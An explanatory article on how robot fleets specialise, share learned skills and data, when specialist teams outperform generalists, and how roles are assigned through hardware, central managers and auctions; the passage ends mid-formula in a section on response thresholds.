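# Specialised robots and shared robot intelligence: how fleets divide work, pool what they learn, and what this means for safety

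## What robots in a fleet can share, and the ways they can specialise

A robot fleet is a group of robots run by one operator or maker and connected so that data or software can pass between them. A robot that has learned to open a stiff door can send the rest of the fleet the record of its practice or the resulting program, whereas a person cannot copy a skill directly to a colleague. Collective robot intelligence is what a group of robots can do because its members share data, models or skills.

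In a warehouse that fills online orders, some robots might pick goods off shelves, others pack them into boxes, and a few clean the floor. A robot's role is the job, or set of jobs, it has within the fleet. The robots may also differ in embodiment, which means physical form, including joints, hands, sensors, size and strength. A picker might be an arm on a wheeled base, and a cleaner a low machine with brushes and a water tank but no way to grip objects.

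A robot's policy is the learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. The policies most relevant here are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gives a network a skill by adjusting its parameters, so copying the parameters copies the skill. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network used as a policy. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue bottle in the box", and outputs robot actions.

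"Specialist" can mean a machine built for one task, a policy trained on one task, or a versatile robot that does one task all day. A generalist is a robot or policy meant to do many tasks, and some generalist policies are meant to control many types of robot. A robot trained as a generalist can therefore work as a specialist, and a good deal of confusion about fleets comes from people not saying which sense they mean.

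### Specialising by body, by training and by assignment

The warehouse's floor cleaner is specialised by its body. Its sensors and motors differ from a picking arm's, so its policy has to map different inputs to different outputs. The arm's policy, if copied onto the cleaner, would produce commands for joints that the cleaner does not have.

Two arms with identical hardware can also specialise if engineers train one on thousands of packing attempts and the other on thousands of picking attempts. Their parameters then differ, so each arm can do something the other cannot, or cannot do as well. An engineer could turn the picker into a packer by overwriting its parameters, but it would lose what it had learned about picking unless someone had kept a copy of the old ones.

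Now suppose both arms run the same VLA with the same parameters. One receives an instruction to take items from a shelf, and the other to close boxes. An observer would see two specialists, but the arms differ only in their text instructions, so swapping the instructions would swap their roles.

Specialising robots by body or by training makes their knowledge differ, but assigning them different tasks does not by itself. Assignment does change what each robot experiences. If one arm works with shelves for a month and another with boxes, their logs will record different work. The arms stay interchangeable if the operator pools these logs and trains one new policy for both. But if each arm trains only on its own logs, their skills gradually diverge because they were assigned different tasks.

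### What can pass between robots

The most basic thing robots can share is raw experience: camera images, joint readings, the commands they issued, and whether each attempt worked. These records are bulky, but engineers can reuse them later to train new policies. They also contain everything the cameras recorded, including people.

Maps and descriptions of objects are more compact and closer to ready for use. A cleaning robot can use a map that a picking robot made, because the position of a shelf does not depend on the body of the robot that recorded it. Warehouses adopted this early. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) cites Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, which had 1,000 machines contributing to a shared model of their surroundings and navigating by it.

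A whole policy, meaning a finished skill, is harder to share because the receiving robot needs a similar enough body, with cameras in roughly similar places. In 2011 Waibel and colleagues judged that most robot data depended so closely on particular hardware that only identical robots could reuse it, which is why much of the later research concerns transfer between different robot bodies.

Robots can also share part of a policy. Engineers can divide a network into a large backbone that all the robots share and small task modules, each added for one task. The warehouse's arms could then run the same backbone and exchange only the module for a new kind of box.

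Fleet learning combines several of these exchanges in a loop. Many robots gather experience, training on that experience improves a policy, and the robots receive the improved policy. This loop came later than the first large attempts at sharing between robots, which concentrated on facts and instructions.

### RoboEarth and RoboBrain

RoboEarth began in 2009 as a four-year project to build a network and database where robots could store what they had learned about their surroundings and tasks, according to *A new world wide web strictly for robots* from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The database held models of objects, maps of rooms, and "action recipes", step-by-step task descriptions that people could also read. A recipe for serving a drink listed the steps in the required order (drive to the bottle, grasp it, drive to the bed, hand it over).

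Each robot had its own hand-written skills for movements such as turning a wheel or closing a finger. The recipes called these skills by standard names, such as MoveTo and Grasp, so two robots with different wheels could follow the same recipe. Where the robots' bodies differed too much for that, the design allowed a recipe to branch. A robot with a capable hand would pick up the bottle, while a robot with only a tray would wait for somebody to place the bottle on it.

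Waibel and colleagues reported three demonstrations. In the first, two types of football-playing robot, with different wheels and incompatible software, took turns in a maze of 48 squares. Each robot downloaded a table of scores for the possible moves from every square, used it to find its way, updated the scores and uploaded the table. After enough rounds, every robot took the shortest path. In the second, a robot that started with no knowledge of a mock hospital room downloaded the recipe, the map and the object models, and served a drink to a patient. In the third, an arm with accurate sensing worked out the radius and axis of a cupboard door's swing and uploaded them, and a service robot with poorer sensing used them to open the door.

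The cupboard door is a small example of a different kind of robot using a specialist's knowledge, which was possible because the knowledge was about the door rather than the arm. The demonstrations were proofs of concept, described without success rates or a timed comparison against a robot working alone. They also required a lot of human preparation, since people had defined the common skills and vocabulary in advance.

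In *RoboBrain* (2014), Saxena, Jain and colleagues built a graph of concepts joined by labelled relations, drawing on internet sources such as Wikipedia and the results of several robotics research groups. *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (2018) contrasts this graph with RoboEarth, which represented knowledge as logical statements. The graph held 44,347 concepts and 98,465 relations. A concept could be a word, an image, a way of gripping, or a set of parameters learned by another group's algorithm. Each concept and relation also had a probability of being correct, which depended on the trust placed in its source and on feedback from users. About 15,000 of the concepts had only one link, and many of those were abstractions, such as political ideas, with no obvious use to a robot.

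In one example, a robot carrying eggs could query the graph for the properties of an egg carton, learn that it was fragile, and retrieve motion parameters suited to fragile things. Saxena and colleagues tested the idea on an existing path planner whose designers had previously entered such properties by hand. The planner ranked its paths best when it drew properties from RoboBrain, less well with a single internet source, and worst without either.

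A second test, on turning written commands into sequences of actions, had more mixed results. The researchers stored two algorithms in the graph, one trained on making ramen and the other on making affogato, and the robot used whichever answer had the higher combined score for confidence and prior trust. On a measure of how closely the steps matched the correct ones, this combination scored 34.2, against 31.7 and 23.7 for the algorithms alone. On a measure of whether the steps meant the right thing, it scored 24.2, while the affogato algorithm alone scored 27.0. *RoboBrain* presents the combination as the better performer, but on the second measure, access to another specialist's knowledge made the robot slightly worse.

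### Google's 2016 experiments with pooled practice

Researchers at Google and its sister companies took a different approach, which didn't rely on people writing descriptions of objects such as doors or bottles. In an early project, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time to collect over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, and trained one network on them all. They reported this work in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*. Later that year, *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) summarised further experiments that differed in what the arms shared.

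Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, pooled raw experience. Their method was reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earn more. At every time step each arm sent a central server four things: the state x, the action u, the reward r and the next state x′. The server trained a network Q(x, u) to estimate the total future reward of taking action u in state x. It did so by shrinking the squared gap between Q(x, u) and the target

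y = r + γV(x′),

where V(x′) is the estimated value of the state that followed and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. At the start of each new attempt, every arm copied the latest policy from the server.

The target doesn't depend on which arm made the record or which version of the policy that arm was running, so the server could pool all the records. But pooling assumes that the same action in the same state leads to roughly the same next state on every arm. A longer or weaker arm would break that assumption, and its records would be misleading for the others.

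Two robot arms that shared their records learned to pull open a door in about 2.5 hours without any human demonstration, and the resulting policy opened it in all 20 trials. One arm alone needed well over four hours. The door stayed in one position throughout, and the network received sensor readings of the arm and door instead of camera images, so the experiment measured learning speed but didn't test how well the robots could cope with variety. On a simpler task, reaching for a point in space, two or four arms learned faster than one, but four brought little gain over two.

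In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) focused on variety. They gave each of four robot arms a door with a handle that differed in look and mechanics, and guided each arm by hand through one opening. Each arm then improved a simple controller that only had to work on its own door, while a single network was trained to reproduce what all four controllers did, using camera images. The computer beside each robot stored the bulky recordings and sent only updates to the network's parameters to the central server.

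In 50 trials per robot, all four arms opened a door that none of them had practised on, in most positions. When the researchers moved one camera by four or five centimetres, the arms succeeded a little over half the time. A policy trained on one robot and one door failed both tests. That comparison changes both the number of robots and the number of doors, so a single arm that practised on every door in turn might have generalised too. The safest reading is that varied experience made the policy general, and that having four robots was a quick way to get it.

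In the pushing experiment, ten arms pooled their recordings of 50,000 random pushes in bins of household objects (Finn and Levine, 2016, *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*). The researchers used the recordings to train a network to predict the next camera images from the current ones and a planned movement. A person then clicked on a point of an object and on the place where it should go. The robot sampled candidate movements, predicted the result of each, made the most promising one and then planned again. With objects absent from the training data, it brought the chosen point to within 2.5 pixels of the goal on average, from a starting distance of 5.1. The best of the simple rules tested for comparison reached 3.2. The gain is modest and the spread of results overlaps, but a predictive model can be used for more than one goal, unlike a door-opening policy.

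In manipulation research, robots have since largely moved from sharing hand-built databases to sharing learned policies, though maps remain useful to any fleet that moves around. One likely reason is that a database of recipes needs people to name every object and define every skill, while pooled practice needs robots, time and a way to score success. Errors are harder to find in a learned policy, because nobody can read a network's parameters and spot the wrong step as they could in an action recipe.

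The 2016 experiments also did not address the warehouse's problem, because in each of them every arm practised the same job on nearly identical hardware. Yahya and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested, as future work, that mixed fleets might split each policy into a public part, trained on all the robots' experience, and a private part for the details of one robot's body. Gu and colleagues' suggestion for future work was to train a separate policy on each robot and then combine the policies by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of others.

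A picker and a packer both have to recognise a bottle and grip it without crushing it, so each might benefit from the other's practice. But the two jobs might require different changes to the shared parameters, causing interference, the loss of skill at one task through training on another. Sharing can also spread a bad grip to every arm overnight, just as fast as a good one. That would be a common-cause failure, in which several machines fail from a single origin. In 2011, Waibel and colleagues foresaw legal, privacy and safety problems from shared robot data, but thought them small compared with the technical difficulty of sharing anything at all, much of which has since been overcome.

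## When a team of specialists outperforms a team of generalists

Suppose the warehouse has two identical arms on wheeled bases. Each could handle whole orders, from shelf to label, or one could pick while the other packs and labels. Dividing the work gives each robot fewer jobs to learn, but it adds handovers, and one robot may have to wait for the other. Researchers who train teams of simulated robots have often assumed that specialising helps and designed their methods to encourage it. Two theories from 2025 set out conditions under which it does, one concerning congestion and the other concerning how the team's reward depends on each member's effort.

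### Robots that get in each other's way

The congestion model adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a program runs when it is spread over several processors. If 40% of the program has to run one step at a time, adding processors can make it at most 2.5 times as fast, because that 40% still takes as long as before. For robots, the equivalent of the part that can't be split is any stage where they have to queue.

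Suppose a job consists of several subtasks. Each takes a fraction f of the time that one robot needs for the whole job, and B robots can do it at once, because there are that many stations or room for that many machines. For a team of N robots, the speed-up on one subtask is

s = min(N, B) / min(N − 1, B),

which is the number of robots that can work on it at once, divided by the number that could if the team had one robot fewer. With two robots, s is 2 if there is room for both and 1 if there is room for only one. With three robots and plenty of room it is 3/2, since the formula measures what the latest robot adds. The speed-up on the whole job is then

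S = 1 / Σ(f / s),

where the sum runs over all the subtasks.

Suppose that in the two-robot warehouse, picking takes 0.5 of the time and has two stations, packing takes 0.3 and has one, and labelling takes 0.2 and has two. Then S = 1 / (0.5/2 + 0.3/1 + 0.2/2) = 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54. A second packing station would raise S to 2. Two generalists could then work twice as fast as one, so specialising could not make the pair any faster. If every subtask had only one station, S would be 1, a second generalist would add nothing under the model, and the robots would do better to take different subtasks. The warehouse can therefore deal with a shortage of packing stations either by buying another one or by dividing the work between the robots.

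The paper that proposed the model describes S as an upper limit on what generalists can gain, because it leaves out coordination effort. But generalists can sometimes exceed that limit, because the formula assumes that the robots go through the subtasks in step and so reach the packing station together. If the second robot starts half a cycle after the first, it will reach the station after the first has left. In the example, the two robots would never queue, and they would work twice as fast as one robot while sharing a single packing station. The paper acknowledges that the model assumes subtasks follow one another without overlap, and that it doesn't cover generalists that switch roles as they go. S is more useful as a measure of how much the robots are likely to obstruct each other than as a forecast of output.

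Specialists lose time when their work is unevenly divided. A picker and a robot that packs and labels would also work twice as fast together as one robot, because each has exactly half the work. If picking took 60% of the time instead, the second robot would be idle for a third of the day and the pair would be only 1.67 times as fast as one robot, even with instant handovers.

### The Overcooked experiments

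To test the model, the researchers needed a measure of specialisation. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how two agents (here, simulated cooks) distribute their activity over the subtasks. If P₁ and P₂ are the two distributions and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁/M) + ½ Σ P₂ log₂(P₂/M).

The result is 0 if both agents divide their time the same way and 1 if they have no subtask in common. The researchers counted a team as specialised at 0.5 or above, which is a demanding threshold. With two subtasks, a pair scores only 0.19 if one agent spends 75% of its time on the first subtask and the other spends 25%. To reach 0.5, those shares must be about 89% and 11%.

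The first tests checked the model's two extremes on standard benchmarks. One was StarCraft battles, where any number of units can act at once. The other was a simple simulated world with bottlenecks that only one agent could use at a time. The amount of specialisation was close to the prediction in both. The main tests used Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a cooperative video game in which two cooks on a grid put onions and tomatoes into a pot, collect the soup in a bowl and serve it. A generalist cook makes whole soups, while a specialist might only fetch ingredients.

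In the first experiment, the researchers generated 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans, varying the recipe and the number of pots and other stations. They trained two agents in each kitchen by reinforcement learning and kept the best of five runs. Three quarters of the teams specialised. Teams specialised less where S was higher, as the model predicts, with a moderate correlation of −0.49. The average divergence was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, and rose from 0.61 in the most open kitchens to 0.86 in those with the worst bottlenecks. Adding stations other than pots made no significant difference, presumably because soup takes time to cook, whereas agents seldom have to wait for a bowl.

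The model was much worse at predicting whether an individual team would specialise. A statistical classifier that used S to sort teams into specialists and generalists was right 74.2% of the time, but labelling every team specialised would have been right 74.9% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers had weighted the classifier to keep it from neglecting the rarer generalists. Even so, fewer than half of the teams it labelled generalist actually were.

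Part of the trouble was that larger kitchens produced more specialised teams, even after the researchers accounted for bottlenecks. So in the second experiment they kept every kitchen at five by five squares and varied the dividing walls, pots and recipes. Of 140 teams, 58% specialised. The correlation with S strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier correctly sorted 90.9% of a separate test set. Adding a second pot reduced the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.28. One long dividing wall raised it to 0.75, while with every other layout it was between 0.30 and 0.40.

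The third experiment tested whether the size of the kitchen could push teams into roles that did not suit the job. The researchers used seven sizes and added only empty space, so the best strategy never changed. For a three-onion soup, that strategy was for both cooks to make whole soups, which is a divergence of 0. The average divergence was 0.31 in the smallest kitchen, so some teams specialised wrongly even there, and 0.75 in the largest, where the agents also had more to explore. The average reward fell from 13.7 in the smallest kitchen to 6.7 in the largest. Divergence did not rise evenly across the sizes in between, and for a one-onion soup it did not differ significantly between the smallest and largest kitchens. When the researchers kept the amount of exploration constant, the reward for three-onion soup still fell as the kitchen grew, but specialisation showed no clear trend.

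Their explanation is that a specialist has less to learn, since it needs only a few routes and stations. Learners that struggle with a large problem end up with roles because roles are easier to find. So if a simulated fleet divides its work into roles, its designers can't conclude that the division is efficient without training a good generalist team and comparing the output. On real robots, though, where practice takes hours and wears out hardware, a strategy that is easier to learn may be worth some lost output.

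### How the reward for a team favours specialists

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, studied a team's reward instead of its floor plan. In their model each robot has one unit of effort to divide among the tasks. An inner rule T turns all the efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer rule U combines the task scores into a single reward for the team:

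R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M)).

The heterogeneity gain, ΔR = R_het − R_hom, is the difference between the best reward available when robots may divide their effort differently from one another (R_het) and the best available when every robot has to divide its effort in the same way (R_hom).

Suppose two robots share two tasks, picking and packing. Each task's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts on it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If one robot only picks and the other only packs, both tasks score 1, so the team's reward is 1. If the robots have to act alike, the best they can do is split their effort evenly, which gives each task a score of 0.5 and the team a reward of 0.5. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between these rewards, 0.5. If each task's score is instead the average of the two robots' efforts, the gain is zero,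 because specialists and robots that split their effort evenly both give each task an average of 0.5.

The gain of zero depends on robots being able to split their effort. If each robot has to choose a single task, two robots that act alike both pick or both pack, so the other task is left undone and the team scores 0. The specialists still score 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. Both cases can apply to the same warehouse, because a robot can spend half its time on each job over a whole shift, but at any one moment it is either at the shelf or at the packing table.

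The table gives the gain for two robots and two tasks under each combination of rules.

| Team's reward | Task's score | Gain if effort can be split | Gain if each robot picks one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst task | Best robot's effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worst task | Average effort | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of tasks | Best robot's effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of tasks | Average effort | 0 | 0 |
| Best task | Best robot's or average effort | 0 | 0 |
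| Any of these | Least effort by any robot | 0 | 0 |

The general results concern the curvature of the two rules, which describes how a rule's score changes when a fixed total effort on a task is shared more equally among the robots. A rule is Schur-convex if more equal sharing never raises the score, and Schur-concave if it never lowers the score. Scoring by the best robot's effort is Schur-convex, and scoring by the least effort is Schur-concave. An average is both, because it depends only on the total.

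Amir and colleagues prove that specialising gains nothing if the inner rule is Schur-concave. They start with any plan that uses specialists and divide the total effort on each task equally among all the robots. The robots then all act alike and stay within their budgets, and no task's score falls, so identical robots can match any team of specialists.

The inner rule is strictly Schur-convex if any move towards more equal shares lowers the score. When it is, and the team's reward rises whenever any task's score does, specialists outperform generalists unless the best plan for identical robots is for all of them to do the same single task. The proof works by concentrating each task's total effort in as few robots as possible, and when all the robots already do the same task there is nothing to concentrate.

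A mix of specialists may do no better than a team of identical robots, even when each robot contributes more by sticking to one task. Suppose that a robot that puts effort r into a task contributes r², perhaps because it wastes time changing its gripper whenever it changes jobs. A full-time packer contributes 1, while two half-time packers contribute a quarter each, or half as much in total. But if the team's reward is the sum of the task scores, two full-time packers score 2, the same as a picker and a packer. The mixed team does better when customers need items both picked and packed, so that the lowest task score sets the reward. If returns diminish instead, so that each robot contributes the square root of its effort, two half-time packers contribute about 1.41 between them, and specialising cannot help.

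The outer rule is harder to analyse because the sum of the task scores can change from plan to plan. Where that sum is fixed, Amir and colleagues prove that a strictly Schur-convex outer rule removes the advantage of specialists. The team then does best by putting all its effort into one task, which identical robots can do just as well. A job therefore favours specialists most when each task needs one committed robot and the team fails if any task is neglected.

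These theorems describe a single choice of effort, without movement or time. Amir and colleagues tested them in simulations where agents had to learn, comparing teams in which each agent had its own network with teams that shared one. In the simplest simulation, two agents only had to allocate effort between two tasks, and the gain from separate networks was 0.504, close to the theoretical 0.5. In another, agents moved towards two goals, and their effort on each goal was measured by how close they were to it. When the reward required an agent near both goals, agents with separate networks went to different goals, while those with a shared network tended to head for the midpoint. The gain was smaller, at 0.21, but clearly positive.

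In a game of tag with two chasers and two runners, the gain from specialising was largest when the chasers earned a reward only after catching both runners, as the theory predicts. Another predicted gain was less convincing, at 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44 across nine training runs. In a football drill that added the same kind of reward to the usual one for moving the ball towards the goal, teams with separate networks did better when the added reward called for one player on the ball and another on the opponent. They showed no clear advantage under two control rewards.

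Agents with separate networks did worse when the best plan was for all of them to go to the same goal. They took longer to learn to agree and were still behind when training ended. Amir and colleagues expect longer training to close that gap, but a real fleet needs time for it.

### One policy that produces different behaviour

The theorems compare robots that act alike with robots that act differently, not one policy with several. Robots that share a single policy can therefore still count as specialists for the purposes of the heterogeneity gain, as with the two arms that swapped roles when they swapped instructions.

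Amir and colleagues demonstrated this with the two-goal task. They gave the agents that shared a network a sensor for detecting nearby agents. As they gradually increased its range, the advantage of separate networks shrank and then disappeared. Agents that could sense each other received different inputs, so the shared network gave them different actions and they headed for different goals. Adding an identification number to each agent's input can have a similar effect. The sensor test used only four training runs, but its results agree with earlier research.

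So a positive heterogeneity gain is a reason to give robots different roles, but it isn't by itself a reason to train different policies. With a shared policy, each robot needs an input that indicates its role, such as a written instruction, a number or a view of its neighbours. Separate policies become more attractive where robots can't see or signal to each other, or where one network can't learn all the roles well.

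Neither theory deals properly with robots that have different bodies. The congestion model assumes that all agents are equally capable, and the theorems about effort assume that robots are interchangeable. Amir and colleagues point out that when robots' abilities differ from the start, it is often trivially necessary for them to behave differently. For example, a floor cleaner that cannot grip cannot pick up bottles, whatever the shape of the reward. They also note that their framework may not cover tasks in which several robots handle objects together, as warehouse arms might.

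### Prorok's "mixture-of-robots"

Amanda Prorok of the University of Cambridge, one of the three researchers, makes a broader case for specialists in *Extending robot minds through collective learning*, a viewpoint article in *Science Robotics* (Prorok, 2025). She argues that the trend towards generalist robots run by massive single models is unsustainable, and proposes a "mixture-of-robots" in which diverse specialised robots learn and work together. Gardner (2025), in a fuller account for Cambridge's computer science department, reports that Prorok wants robots specialised "both in mind and body", with many models that learn from the start to work with one another.

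Her first reason is that the returns to making a model larger diminish, so each further improvement takes disproportionately more data, energy and time. If errors fell with the tenth root of the amount of training data, for example, halving them would take 1,024 times as much data. A company that needs a good packing robot can stop improving its model much earlier than one that wants a single model to do every job in every building.

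The second advantage of specialists is speed. Prorok says that large models can need hundreds of gigabytes of working memory, so they have to run on computers outside the robot, and that they respond too slowly for many kinds of control. A controller that issues 100 commands a second has a hundredth of a second to compute each one. A small specialist policy can run inside the robot and keep working when the network connection fails.

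Prorok also argues that robots can acquire some skills only in groups. For example, an arm can't learn to pass a box to another arm by practising alone. She expects models that learn together to become better at recognising their own limits, and so when they need help from another. A packer that has often worked beside a picker might learn to pass back a bottle it can't grip instead of crushing it.

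Her last reason is resilience. She argues that in nature, cooperation among specialised parts makes the whole more intelligent and resilient. The most persuasive version of this argument for robots is that if a fleet runs several different policies, no single program's failure will stop every machine.

These reasons fit together. A robot that packs thousands of times a day doesn't need a model that can also cook, and its owner shouldn't have to pay for one or wait for its answers. Prorok has said she wants the article to start a debate, and each part of the case is open to challenge.

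The argument about practice time depends on how much the specialists share. Suppose each of ten jobs takes 1,000 hours of practice, and 600 of those hours teach skills that every job needs, such as gripping objects and avoiding obstacles. Ten specialists that learn separately need 10,000 hours. If they learned the common skills only once, they would need 600 hours plus ten times 400, or 4,600. That saving is the main attraction of a shared model, although interference between the jobs could reduce it. Prorok's specialists would learn together, so they might save much of the same time, but only by sharing data or parts of their networks. The dispute is then about how much of the network to share, which only measurements can settle.

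The speed argument is strongest against the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, 200 gigabytes holds 100 billion parameters, whereas Gardner quotes Prorok as saying that current robot controllers have millions or billions. A policy with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful computer inside a robot. Engineers can also let a large model choose a movement a few times a second while a small, fast controller on the robot carries it out. This divides the work within one robot without requiring the robots to specialise.

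Group skills are a good reason to train robots together, but robots that train together can still share a policy. In the two-goal simulation, agents with identical networks learned to divide the goals between them once they could sense each other. Prorok also expects specialist models to estimate their own limits more accurately, but experiments would need to test this.

Either kind of team can be more resilient. Suppose a picker and a packer each work 90% of the time, their failures are independent, and neither can do the other's job. Orders go out only when both are working, which is 81% of the time. Two equally reliable generalists would average 90% of full output, because when one breaks down the other can still do both jobs at half the team's normal rate. They would stop completely 1% of the time, compared with 19% for the specialists. A larger fleet of specialists loses less output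 because it can keep several robots for each job, and a stock of picked items would let the packer keep working when the picker breaks down briefly.

But if both generalists run the same policy, a common-cause failure could stop them together, and the 1% figure would be far too optimistic. An operator could try to reduce that risk by giving the robots different policies. If each policy can do several jobs, the robots could still cover for each other after ordinary breakdowns, but this would take more training and testing.

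Fleets can also become more resilient by sharing resources other than skills. Robohub's *resource sharing boosts robotic resilience* covers work on this at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne. The article raises the possibility of swarm robots that dock with each other to pass on energy and information. A robot with a flat battery could then get back to work, though a packing robot with a broken gripper would still need a replacement that can pack.

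Some theoretical work in biology suggests that flexible members of a group do better than rigid specialists when conditions vary a lot or individuals often fail, so the comparison with nature also needs care. Treating a group of robots as one distributed mind raises another problem. The term "mixture-of-robots" echoes "mixture of experts", a design in which a network sends each input to a few of its specialised parts. Those parts have fixed connections, while mobile robots may meet once and never again. *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence* (Werfel, 2026) argues that systems with fixed connections and systems of moving units compute and learn by fundamentally different mechanisms. Methods that coordinate specialists inside a network may therefore not work for specialised robots in a warehouse.

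Prorok's case is strongest for robots with specialised bodies, since software can't remove the differences between wheels, brushes and grippers. For robots with the same body, it depends on the job. Dividing the work makes sense in a crowded workplace, or when every task needs one robot committed to it, but the operator can often do this by giving each robot different instructions under a single shared policy. Training separate policies is worth the extra resources only if it also brings faster control, better skill at each job or protection against a shared fault.

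## How robots are given roles and change them

When a fleet divides work such as picking and packing, each robot needs a role, and that role may have to change when orders pile up or a machine stops. An operator can set the roles at purchase by buying different hardware for each job. Robots that can do several jobs need another method, which might be a central program, an auction, a rule that each robot applies on its own, or a written instruction to a model that they all run. One fleet can combine several of these methods, as Amazon's does.

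### Roles fixed by hardware

When a robot's hardware fixes its role, the operator uses a forecast of the work to decide how many machines of each type to buy. Nobody has to assign the floor cleaner to cleaning, and engineers can design each machine for its job.

Amazon started with a single type of robot, which moved shelves, when it bought Kiva Systems in 2012. Kiva's robots were already sharing maps. Amazon announced its millionth robot on 30 June 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), and it gives the number of sites as more than 300. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reported in October that the company plans to more than double its stock of robotic arms during 2026.

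Amazon uses eight robotic systems at its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana. Hercules, a low drive unit, carries shelves of goods to workers who pick out items, and Titan does the same with loads up to twice as heavy. The Sparrow arm moves single items between containers. The Robin arm lifts finished packages off a conveyor belt, and the Cardinal arm stacks packages of up to 50 pounds (23 kg) in carts, which a mobile robot called Proteus takes to the loading dock. Amazon estimates that its newest warehouses will be 25% more productive, but the estimate covers all the technology together, so it doesn't show how much the specialised hardware contributes.

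These roles are hard to change. Some of Amazon's mobile robots have a lifting mechanism for shelves, while others of similar size have a conveyor belt on top that ejects one package at a time, so neither kind can do the other's job. Some robots are also restricted to certain areas. Hercules and Titan navigate by floor markers, and Amazon keeps them in areas that only authorised specialists may enter, whereas Proteus can move among people. Spare Hercules units therefore can't help with a backlog of carts at the loading dock. If the mix of work differs from the forecast, some machines stand idle while others fall behind, and the operator has to buy or refit robots.

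### Central managers

Amazon's central planning software, rather than hardware, determines which of several hundred Hercules units should fetch a particular shelf. Each unit makes some of its own decisions about how to move.

A central manager of this kind assigns open tasks based on the state of every robot, such as its position, battery charge and abilities. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, gives the example of a car factory with two models of humanoid. Only the model with dexterous hands can fit trim clips, so the manager rules out the other model and chooses among the remaining robots by location and battery charge.

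Amazon has added a set of neural networks called DeepFleet to manage traffic among robots that already have their tasks, and says that it cuts the fleet's travel time by 10%. The company's technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), tests how well the networks predict that traffic. Each network used recent robot movements to predict the next 60 seconds, in seven days of records from seven warehouse floors left out of training. The network with the best results overall placed robots about 8.7 metres from their true positions on average, after adjustment for timing, and misjudged the time lost to congestion by 3.4%. Good forecasts could help a planner avoid jams, but these tests didn't measure whether DeepFleet cuts travel time by 10%.

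Some experimental managers assign tasks using a large language model, an AI program that works with text. In EMOS, a system that Nguyen and colleagues describe, software turns each robot's engineering description into a "robot resume" that includes limits such as arm reach. A central language model proposes the assignments, and a separate model for each robot checks whether that robot can do its part. Another team compared central, decentralised and combined planning in simulation. The central planner sometimes failed to detect conflicts between robots, while the decentralised models spent many rounds repeating similar proposals. The combined approach, in which each robot checked a central proposal, had the highest success rate on all four tasks but needed more calls to the language models.

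A manager can choose badly if its information is out of date or its description of a robot is incomplete. For example, a humanoid may be able to reach a heavy box but not lift it without falling over. If every assignment comes from one server, the robots get no new work when that server or its network fails.

### Auctions

In an auction, each robot's software estimates how difficult a task would be for that robot and sends the estimate as a bid to the other robots or to an auctioneer. The robot with the lowest bid gets the task. Because the bid already reflects distance, battery, skill and any other factors the software considers, the robots don't have to send anyone a full description of themselves.

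Suppose the warehouse has one item to pick and a box from another order to pack, so the two jobs can go on at the same time. The two arms estimate these times:

| Robot | Picking | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arm B | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |

If each arm may win only one job and picking comes up first, arm A wins it with a bid of 4. Arm B then has to pack, which takes 12 minutes and brings the total work to 16 minutes. A manager that compared all possible assignments would have arm A pack and arm B pick, for a total of 11 minutes, with both jobs finished after 6 minutes. The auction would have produced the same result if packing had come up first. Auctioning jobs one at a time is quick, but it can commit a robot to one job when it would have saved more time on a later one.

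The best result also depends on what the bids measure. If arm A is allowed to win both jobs, it can do them in 9 minutes, which is the least total work, but the second job finishes 3 minutes later than if the arms had split the jobs. An operator might accept that delay to save electricity or reduce wear, but not if a lorry is waiting.

More elaborate auctions let each robot bid on a sequence of tasks. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, robots tell their neighbours the highest bids they know of, who won and when the information was updated, until they all agree, so they need no central auctioneer. Bids here represent the value of doing a task, so the highest wins. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method avoids conflicting assignments even when robots have different information. It also achieves at least half the greatest possible total value if the robots' information is accurate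 and each extra task adds less value the more a robot has already taken on. That guarantee doesn't apply to an auction of costs like the one above. If arm B needed 100 minutes to pack, auctioning the picking first would lead to 104 minutes of work instead of 11.

Humanoid robots have used a simple form of bidding in real matches at RoboCup, a robot football competition. Each robot's walking software estimated how long it would take to reach the ball, the robots shared their estimates, and the one with the shortest time became the attacker. The designers added a mechanism to limit how often the robots swapped roles. Warehouse robots would need something similar, since two arms with nearly equal bids could otherwise keep swapping jobs without finishing either.

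### Response thresholds

Robots can also divide work without bids or a manager, using a rule that biologists developed to explain how ants and other social insects share tasks. Each task gives off a signal of how urgent it is. In the warehouse this might be the number of items waiting at the packing table. Each robot has a threshold for each task, and decides at random whether to respond, with probability

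P = s² / (s² + t²),

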